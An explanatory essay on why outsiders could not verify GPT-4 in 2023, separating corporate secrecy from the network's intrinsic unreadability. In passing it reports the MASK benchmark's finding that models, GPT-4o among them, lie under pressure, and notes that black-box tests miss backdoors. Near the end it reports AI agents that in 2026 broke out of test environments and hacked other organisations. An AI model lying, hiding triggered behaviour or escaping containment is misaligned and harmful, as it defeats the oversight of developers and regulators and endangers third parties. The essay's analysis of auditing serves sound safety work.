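# Secrecy and unreadability in the 2023 arguments about verifying GPT-4

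## Two reasons outsiders could not check GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that replies to text with text. The American company OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023, with a report that left out most of how the company had built it. Critics objected that nobody outside OpenAI could verify such a model, and they gave two reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first was corporate secrecy, meaning that OpenAI chose not to publish facts it knew about GPT-4. The second was intrinsic opacity, meaning that nobody, including OpenAI's engineers, could explain in human terms what the network computes, even with access to every file. OpenAI could have ended the secrecy by publishing some files, but this would not have made the network's computation explainable.

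### How OpenAI makes a language model

A model like GPT-4 is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in text as numbers and produces a probability for each word that might come next. The architecture is the design of the calculation, meaning its size, its layers and how they connect. The weights are the numbers the calculation uses, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers choose the architecture but not the weights, which start out random and get their final values from training.

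Training has two stages, which OpenAI (2023) described for a general audience seven months after the release. In pre-training, the network goes through trillions of words, predicting each next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. This can take a supercomputer months. The result is a "base model", which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for much else. If someone asked the GPT-4 base model to write a story about a princess, it would usually continue the request with something like "who loves horses" instead of writing the story.

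Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Then they ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, across another 33,000 prompts, and a separate network (the "reward model") learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human involvement. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original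 GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model's behaviour to the stated preferences of one group of people, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to human values at large. More important here, the contractors rated answers without ever seeing the calculations behind them, and nothing in the procedure required anyone to look at those calculations.

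When training ends, the developer has a file of weights and a fairly short program that runs the network. It also holds everything that went into the training: the text, the training code, the contractors' ratings, and the results of internal tests. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, but a model whose weights it published in 2025 gives an idea of what such a file is like. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, which fill 60.8 gibibytes, so they fit on a single high-end graphics processor. The file contains numbers, with no comments explaining what any of them is for.

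A paying user of GPT-4 saw none of this. OpenAI sold access through its API, which let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. According to the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, developers had to join a waitlist and could then send only text, because the image feature was not yet public. The name "gpt-4" referred to whichever version OpenAI currently recommended, and the company would switch to new versions automatically. Developers who wanted a fixed version could request the March model by name, which OpenAI promised to support until June 14. If an outsider found a fault in April, others therefore had about two months to look for it in the same model. Even then, the model might reply differently from one attempt to the next. Liao and Vaughan (2023) noted in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that the same prompt can draw different responses and that providers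 often do not say what an update has changed.

### Three forms of opacity

In 2016, well before GPT-4, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in a paper on machine-learning algorithms. John Danaher discussed her paper in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), where he labelled the forms intentional, illiterate and intrinsic, and admitted that he had conflated them.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. The people who run a system conceal how it works, either because that knowledge is valuable or because outsiders could use it to game the system. Danaher's example is Google's ranking of search results, to which both motives apply. Illiterate opacity arises because most people cannot read computer code, so they learn nothing from a published program. Intrinsic opacity comes from how machine learning works at scale. The system derives its own rules from an enormous number of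 examples and revises them as it trains, and the resulting rules need not resemble any that a person would use or recognise.

Each form of opacity has its own remedy. Secrecy is a human decision, so people can reverse it. The company can publish, a legislature can make it publish, or a regulator can send in auditors under a duty of confidence, roughly as happens with medicines. Illiteracy can be addressed through education or by hiring someone who can read code. Neither disclosure nor education reduces intrinsic opacity, and the only solution Danaher saw was to redesign systems so that they do not depend on opaque mechanisms.

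If OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4 in March 2023, the secrecy would have ended, but the network would still have been unreadable. An engineer could have run it, measured it, altered it and traced every multiplication from question to answer. She still could not have said which of those billions of multiplications held a given fact, or why the network gave one answer and not another. Liao and Vaughan, writing five months after the release, listed "Massive and Opaque Architectures" and "Proprietary Technology" as separate obstacles to transparency. On the first, they wrote that no existing technique gave a complete picture of a model's knowledge or of the reasoning behind its output. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 makes a related point in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, which says that why general-purpose models behave as they do is "often difficult to predict,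 even for developers".

"Intrinsic" suggests that the condition is permanent, which is disputed. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, presumably because they think it can be done. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, went further and argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and somebody decided that it was fit for that purpose. The public can demand their reasons, and people can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll pointed out that nobody understands the mechanism of a human decision either, and that aircraft are extremely complex yet come with robust guarantees of safety. He granted that systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand mechanically. But he argued that deploying one without establishing what it does is a choice, and that it amounts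 to malpractice when the system turns out to be inadequate.

Kroll's argument holds for OpenAI's reasons for thinking GPT-4 fit for release, which are set out in ordinary documents that people can read. Talk of black boxes tends to hide this. His argument works less well for the model itself. A credit-scoring system has one job, so its owner can test it against that job. GPT-4 has no single purpose to be tested against, because it answers questions, writes code, summarises contracts and does many other things its makers never listed. Liao and Vaughan noted that even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate its capabilities before observing them. Even if building an unreadable network was a choice, the person who has to check it still cannot read it.

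Leave illiteracy aside, since a hired expert makes up for it. Two conditions remain, and they vary independently:

| | Experts can read it | Nobody can fully read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Ordinary open-source code, such as the Linux operating system | An open-weight network, such as gpt-oss-120b |
| **Withheld** | A secret recipe, such as Coca-Cola's | GPT-4 |

Outsiders could not check GPT-4 because its weights were both secret and hard to interpret. The Coca-Cola recipe has only the first problem, since anyone who got hold of it could follow it. The gpt-oss-120b model has only the second, since its weights are public. Publishing GPT-4's weights would have ended the secrecy, but only progress in interpretability could make them readable.

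The table simplifies by treating GPT-4 as a single object. OpenAI withheld several things, and they do not all belong in the same column. The weights are unreadable. A description of the architecture, the instructions to the contractors and the internal test results are ordinary documents that a person can read. The training text falls in between. Any page of it is legible, but no person could read trillions of words, so an outsider would have to search it and take samples.

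### Three things to verify

"Verify" has several meanings in this dispute, as "opaque" does. A person may want to know how a developer made a model, how the model behaves on given inputs, or whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims and dispositions its developers intend, even in situations nobody tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) categorizes the access an outside examiner might get, and its categories help show why these questions differ. With black-box access, the examiner sends inputs and reads outputs, as a user of the API does. White-box access adds the weights and the network's internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test findings.

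*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a convenient test case of wrong answers. The researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

To establish how the model behaves on this question, an examiner needs only the question, the replies and the true date, so black-box access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, calls such access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but treats it as the minimum an auditor should have because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit. Three tries are enough to show that the model does not reliably produce the date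 and that it guesses when told not to. Secrecy did not stop anyone from running such tests on GPT-4, though the changing versions made the results harder to reproduce.

The model guesses because of how its developers made it. Kalai and colleagues offer a general explanation in two parts. The first concerns pre-training and holds even if the training text contains no errors. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at telling the two apart. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell a right birthday from a wrong one if it has barely seen it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second part concerns grading.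 Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well on them reward guessing.

To test whether this explains the three wrong dates, an examiner would have to search the training text for Kalai's birthday and find out how the developer had rewarded admissions of ignorance. Questioning the model again will not supply that information, and most likely neither will examining the weights. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of data and training methods as possible only with outside-the-box access. An outsider would likewise have needed the base model, as well as the finished one, to check OpenAI's statement at GPT-4's launch that the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right and that post-training weakened the match.

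For alignment, a different worry is that the model knew the right date and gave a false one anyway. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) devised a way to tell ignorance from lying. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and note what it asserts. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief, and an earlier assertion that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. By this standard DeepSeek-V3 did not lie about the birthday, because its replies disagreed with one another and so showed no belief to contradict. But GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, lied in 44.5 percent of about 1,500 cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

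Ren and colleagues needed only questions and answers for this, so an API user can catch a model lying. But verifying alignment requires evidence that rules out harmful dispositions, and a test like this one can only fail to find them. A model with a perfect score on 1,500 cases might still lie in the next one. Casper and colleagues observe that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. To do more than sample behaviour, an examiner would have to identify the model's dispositions from the network itself. Outsiders could not do this in March 2023, because OpenAI withheld the weights and nobody had a method of reading them.

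## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, and what it would have shown

OpenAI's 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes only in outline how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual type of network for language models. OpenAI pre-trained it on publicly available data, such as text from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies. It then adjusted the model with human feedback, as it had done with InstructGPT. The company declined to give further details about the network's design or size, the hardware, the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), how it assembled the training data, or the training method.

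Much of the rest of OpenAI's report is about tests. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10 percent. Raters who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts preferred GPT-4's 70.2 percent of the time. OpenAI had more than 50 experts try to provoke dangerous answers, and it found that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. It admitted that people could still get around the safeguards. The public learned a good deal about how GPT-4 behaved in OpenAI's own tests. A customer with API access could repeat the exams, but not the tests whose questions OpenAI kept private, such as the internal accuracy tests on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 19 percentage points.

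OpenAI also wrote that it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and that it planned to share more technical details with additional third parties. It said these third parties would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. In effect, they would help OpenAI decide what to publish rather than audit the model. OpenAI named no third parties and gave no dates.

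### Competition first, safety later

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said around the time of the launch that competition was the main one. He told Fortune that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do harm (Kahn, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, 2023). He also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) also wrote that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it,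 and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 in the near term.

Computer security researchers have long debated safety arguments for secrecy like OpenAI's. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against secrecy back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They grant that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it, because the flaws remain and fewer people are looking for them. This is an argument against using secrecy to protect GPT-4 from users who want to trick it. It is a much weaker argument against Sutskever's worry that other people would build equally capable models and misuse them, because publishing the details of GPT-4 would help them build those models. Sutskever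 also conceded part of the case for openness. He told Vincent that if more people studied the models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good", and he said that OpenAI gave some research institutions access for this purpose.

Journalists suggested copyright as another motive. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, some of it copyrighted, and artists were already suing the makers of image generators over their training data. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, and Sutskever did not reply. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) also raised copyright as a possible motive, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's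 request for comment.

### What each item could have answered

The items on OpenAI's list bear very unevenly on the questions of how OpenAI made GPT-4, how it behaves and whether it is aligned.

An engineer who knew GPT-4's architecture and size could have estimated what it costs to run, and a rival could have tried to copy it. But these details would have revealed almost nothing about how the model behaves. OpenAI's own report contains good evidence of this, in a comparison of replies from an early version of GPT-4 and a later one. When asked how to make a bomb, the early version began to give an overview and the later version refused. OpenAI attributes such changes to its safety training and mentions no change of architecture, so knowing the architecture and size would not have helped anyone tell the two versions apart.

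The number and type of chips would have helped outsiders estimate the cost and carbon footprint, which OpenAI also withheld, according to Kahn. The hardware does not affect how the model answers a question.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute but published a result that depends on it. A model's "loss" is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls in a regular way as compute grows. To forecast GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to a set of small models, where L is the loss, C is the compute, a and b set the shape of the curve, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. However, the published chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and shows every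 other model's as a fraction of it. Readers could see that the forecast had worked, but they would have needed an absolute figure to compare the result with other companies' models.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss predicts only average error on text. OpenAI noted that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On one test it cited, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well. If compute does not reliably predict a model's capabilities, there is no reason to expect it to predict how the model tends to behave.

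The training data could have revealed more, including whether OpenAI had used pirated books. It would also have helped outsiders interpret GPT-4's behaviour, because a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability if the model has already seen the question. OpenAI did some checks for this itself. It scored GPT-4 on each exam with and without the questions that had appeared in training, and reported the lower score. It also discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Outsiders who suspected that the training data contained other test questions had no way to check.

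OpenAI disclosed more about its training method than its list suggests. To teach GPT-4 when to refuse, it gave copies of GPT-4 a written rubric and had them sort the model's replies into classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. The training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months on this stage, had used feedback from people chatting with ChatGPT, and had trained GPT-4 partly on simulated conversations that GPT-4 itself had written. OpenAI kept the full rubrics and the instructions to the human raters private.

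Of everything on the list, those documents are the most relevant to alignment, because they record what OpenAI rewarded. If they showed that raters gave high marks to confident guesses, a reader would have had good reason to expect GPT-4 to guess confidently. But a model can learn something other than what its developer rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that unwanted behaviour can arise when the instructions to raters leave too much unspecified, and that its models "can still be brittle on unsafe inputs" after the training. So although the documents could have exposed a bad incentive, they could not have shown that good incentives had worked.

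The weights are missing from the list of withheld items, perhaps because nobody expected OpenAI to release them. Of everything withheld, only the weights would have let outsiders study the behaviour of a fixed model for as long as they liked. They would have been of little use for judging whether the model was aligned until somebody learned to read them.

### The leaked design

In the summer of 2023, some of the withheld details apparently leaked, so it is possible to judge how useful a few of them would have been. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that in June the programmer George Hotz claimed GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion weights each. Patel and Wong published a longer account behind a paywall in July, and its details soon spread on Twitter. According to that account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights in 120 layers,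 and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at a cost of about $63 million. OpenAI did not confirm any of these details.

Both accounts describe a "mixture of experts", a network with several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them to process each token. An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token. Hotz described eight experts with 220 billion weights each, while Patel and Wong described 16 with about 111 billion each, two of which are used at a time. The total across the experts is almost the same in both accounts, so they may share a source, or both may be roughly right.

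From these figures anyone can estimate the training compute. Two experts make 222 billion weights, and the leaked text mentions another 55 billion or so that process every token, which brings the number in use to about 280 billion. For each token, each of these weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per weight per token:

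6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹ weights) × (1.3 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, since OpenAI reportedly ran the text through the network twice and the computer code four times. The repeats belong in the count because a second pass takes as much computation as the first. Someone who knew that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion weights, but not that it uses only a minority of them for any given token, would have estimated 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than six times too high.

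The research group Epoch AI also puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, though its figure may rest partly on the same reports. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) combined an estimate for GPT-4 with estimates of data-center capacity to show how far the industry had moved in under three years. A company that can train 20 such models in a month has little to gain from learning GPT-4's size. Regulators also use operation counts. According to an encyclopedia article on the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter safety duties on its developer. On the leaked figures, GPT-4 is above that threshold by a factor of about two. Training the same network on six trillion tokens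 instead of 13 trillion would have taken almost exactly 10²⁵ operations.

So the leak, if accurate, provided real information about how OpenAI made GPT-4 and what it spent. But even if every figure is correct, none of them shows whether GPT-4 would lie to a user under pressure, or whether some trigger would make it write sabotaged code. Another company could build a model with the same 16-expert design, pre-train it on the same 13 trillion tokens, and then post-train it to deceive people. Its estimated compute would be practically identical to GPT-4's, because post-training takes little compute compared with pre-training.

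The leak did not settle even a simpler dispute at the time about GPT-4's behaviour. Many users believed the model had become worse since March, and when its design leaked, a claim circulated that OpenAI had degraded it to save money. OpenAI denied this. Finding out whether a model has changed requires comparing its answers on two dates.

### GPT-4's changing answers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made that comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* OpenAI offered the March and June versions of GPT-4 side by side through its API, so they could put the same questions to both. For one test in the first version of their paper, from July 2023, they asked both models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opens with this result.

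The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that answered "prime" to everything would have scored 100 percent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of those prime as well, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither version did the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors and then state, without trying them, that none worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's habits had changed and that the original paper contained no evidence of lost ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, which is so expensive that companies do not repeat it, whereas the fine-tuning that shapes its behaviour is continual.

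They had a similar objection to the programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, but the June version had started adding extra text around its code, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

In October Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, which is about what a coin would score. Their breakdown of the answers is more informative than the totals:

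| GPT-4 version | Primes recognised (of 500) | Composites recognised (of 500) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |

The June row is just what Narayanan and Kapoor described. The March row fits their account less well, since a model that called everything prime would not have recognised 352 composites. The choice of numbers probably explains this. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of all composites in that range are even, so the March version could probably spot the easy ones.

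The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the March version did, in replies that averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged four characters, just enough for "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the March version's accuracy dropped to 59.6 percent, not far above the June version's 51.0. Most of the decline in accuracy therefore came from a change in whether GPT-4 followed one instruction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and behaviour. They acknowledged that this distinction was little comfort to a business whose software relied on that instruction. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved from 1.2 percent to 37.8 percent.

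Nobody outside OpenAI could say what the company had changed. In a July 20 blog update quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was deteriorating, and thought users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here", because developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

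Published weights would have removed this difficulty. A downloaded file does not change, so anyone could have compared the March and June models in July 2023, or could do so today. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the result only because OpenAI still had the March version on its servers. Even with the weights, an outsider would have needed the record of what OpenAI trained the model on between March and June to explain why the June version stopped writing out its steps. That record falls under "training method" on the list of things withheld.

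### What developers disclose in 2026

Since then OpenAI has published less about its main models. It had announced the size of GPT-3 in 2020. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents for each generation and found that the newer models have more real-world uses while OpenAI shares less detailed information about them. The later documentation mixes product pages, release notes and safety reports. GPT-5 also makes it less clear what there is to disclose, because it is a system of several models with a router that chooses which one handles each request. An outsider who sees a changed answer now has to wonder whether the model changed or the router picked a different one.

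Other companies have also become less transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the drop may have occurred because the team rewrote many of the criteria and scored several companies for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

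Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data and training compute, but most published results of tests for capabilities and risks. The GPT-4 report followed the same pattern, which has since become normal. Companies can disclose more, as IBM did in scoring 95. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee other disclosures, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 even though anyone could download their flagship models.

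European Union law now requires some disclosure, though mostly to officials. According to the European Commission, a developer of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under *Annex XI* to the AI Act, the documentation includes the architecture and number of weights, the training method, the origin and selection of the data, the number of operations, the training time and the energy consumption. This list closely matches what OpenAI declined to reveal in March 2023.

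The public will not see most of this information. Under the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, businesses that build on a model receive the information meant for them automatically, but the Commission's AI Office gets its share only if it requests it and states the legal basis and purpose. Officials must then keep trade secrets confidential. Under the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, a company lists its main datasets and describes its other sources in narrative form. A reader could learn from the summary that a company used a particular archive, but could not search the summary for a test question. Outsiders still have to estimate a model's compute, and the estimates are loose. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI gives a range from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

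An official with the full documentation could replace the leaked figures with the real ones and determine whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. Annex XI does not list the weights, so the documentation alone would not let her rerun an old version or examine its internals.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. In October the Commission made its first prominent use of the power to request information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the behaviour of AI agents that had broken out of test environments at both companies during the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected anyone in the EU. The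 Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6.

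## How critics argued from secrecy and from unreadability in March 2023

GPT-4's first critics had only OpenAI's report and the model's answers to work from. They did not yet have the leaked design or the comparisons of how its answers changed over time. They still produced a range of arguments for distrusting GPT-4 within about two weeks of its release. Some concern what OpenAI withheld, others concern the network itself, and a few move from one to the other within a sentence.

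Two imaginary cases help distinguish arguments that depend on secrecy from those that depend on unreadability. In the first, OpenAI publishes everything on the day of the release, including the weights, the training text and the instructions to its raters, but the network stays unreadable. Any argument that fails in this case depended on secrecy. In the second, OpenAI's engineers can read GPT-4 and know why it gives each answer, but they tell nobody. Any argument that fails in this case depended on the network being unreadable.

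### Unseen data and unrepeatable results

*Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), a Twitter thread complaining about GPT-4's training data, went viral on March 14, the day the model was released. Ben Schmidt, who worked at Nomic, a company that makes maps of large datasets, reposted the thread eight days later. In it, he pointed to the paragraph in which OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the model. He wrote that research on datasets had consistently found that training data affects what a model produces in harmful ways. Anyone deciding where not to use GPT-4 would need to know its built-in biases, he argued, and "OpenAI's choices make this impossible".

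Schmidt had some experience of what open data makes possible. OpenAI had selected web pages for GPT-2 by their upvotes on Reddit, and other people later published a recreation of that collection. Nomic mapped the recreation, and Schmidt reported that it was very easy to find awful material in it. OpenAI then used its original collection as a standard for filtering the much larger web archive that went into GPT-3. Nomic also mapped a public imitation of the GPT-3 data, but Schmidt could not tell whether OpenAI had removed the worst pages from the data it actually used.

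Schmidt's complaint is an argument from secrecy. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's data, he could have mapped it in the same way and would have had no complaint, but he would still have had one if OpenAI could secretly read GPT-4. The argument is mostly a good one, though "impossible" goes too far. Anyone with API access could look for biased answers by asking questions, but they could not trace a bias to its source or use the data to decide which questions to ask.

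In the same thread, Schmidt called neural networks like GPT-4 "notoriously black boxes" and accused OpenAI of setting a standard that would "extend that mystery farther". "Extend" suggests that secrecy adds more of the same mystery. But publishing the training data would have shown which pages the network learned from, while leaving largely unexplained what it does with them.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made the scientific objection most plainly. In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, she said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results "that I can't verify or replicate". Strictly replicating GPT-4 would mean training it again, at great cost. A more modest replication would rerun OpenAI's tests on the same model. Full publication would have made rerunning the tests easy and retraining possible for a rich laboratory.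 Neither requires anyone to understand the network, just as doctors can repeat a drug trial without knowing how the drug works. Luccioni also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed how many hours its human raters had worked or how much carbon the training had emitted. OpenAI could have estimated both from its own records.

Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reports that researchers were excited about the model but frustrated by the secrecy around its engineering. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for AI tweeted that GPT-4 was a product and not science. OpenAI could have met all of these objections by publishing what it had kept secret.

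A remark in Kahn's article for Fortune (2023), published the day after the release, is harder to classify as an argument from secrecy or from unreadability. Sutskever had spoken of a "recipe for producing magic", and Kahn thought such language "seemed designed to sidestep serious discussion of its inner workings". Kahn had a point if he meant GPT-4's architecture, which Sutskever knew and kept to himself. But if he meant what the network computes when it answers a question, Sutskever probably had no serious account to give. A listener could not have told whether Sutskever was withholding an explanation or didn't have one.

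### Marcus's "because"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, argued directly from secrecy to unreadability. In an essay that Communications of the ACM republished, he wrote that OpenAI had not revealed GPT-4's size, its architecture, the energy and number of processors used, or the training data. "Because of all that," he wrote, "we don't know what explains its success". He added that no one knew how to predict its failures either.

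If OpenAI had published the whole list, part of Marcus's conclusion would fail. The facts on the list bear directly on whether GPT-4 passed its exams because it was bigger than earlier models, had better data, or had already seen the questions. But someone asking what explains GPT-4's success may also want to know what the network does when it works through a legal problem, and no item on the list would help with that.

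Developers can know how a model was built and still fail to predict its behavior. OpenAI knew GPT-3's size, architecture and training data. Yet *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that GPT-3's ability to solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning came to light only several months after the model was widely available. Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, also gives an example involving failures. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, extensively before launch, but early versions still behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways.

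So the "because" is mostly wrong. OpenAI's secrecy did keep Marcus from knowing the items on his list, but knowing them would have helped him only a little in predicting which questions GPT-4 would get wrong. For instance, he noticed that GPT-4 seemed to know little about 2023, which the dates of the training text would have told him in advance. He had also predicted more without the list than his conclusion suggests. He had foreseen the kinds of failure, though not the particular ones, and wrote that OpenAI's account of GPT-4's limitations read in some ways like a reprise of an essay he had published a year earlier.

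If OpenAI had been able to read GPT-4 and had kept quiet about it, Marcus would have been right that secrecy kept outsiders from explaining the model. But the important secret would have been OpenAI's ability to read the model, which his list does not mention.

Marcus returned to the subject later in March, after Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human abilities). He objected that outsiders could not test this claim without the training data, because they could not tell which problems were new to the model. His co-author Ernest Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data, so even a freshly written question might be new to the model only the first time it was asked. This argument depends on secrecy alone, since a searchable, up-to-date copy of the data would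 have answered it.

Marcus then wrote that Coca-Cola may keep its formula to itself, but that the public would want hearings if the formula could improve itself and put democracy at risk. He argued that because Microsoft and OpenAI had excluded scientists, "those two companies alone" could do anything about the risks. He demanded transparency and wrote that without it, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down".

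### "Not even their creators"

The most famous document of that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter March 22, and it became public on March 29. The signatories wrote that developers were racing to build digital minds "that no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Marcus signed it, along with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, according to a Verge report quoted by Joe.My.God.

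Publication would not have affected this claim, because the creators already had every file and the claim is that the files were not enough. But the signatories would have been wrong about GPT-4 if OpenAI could secretly read it.

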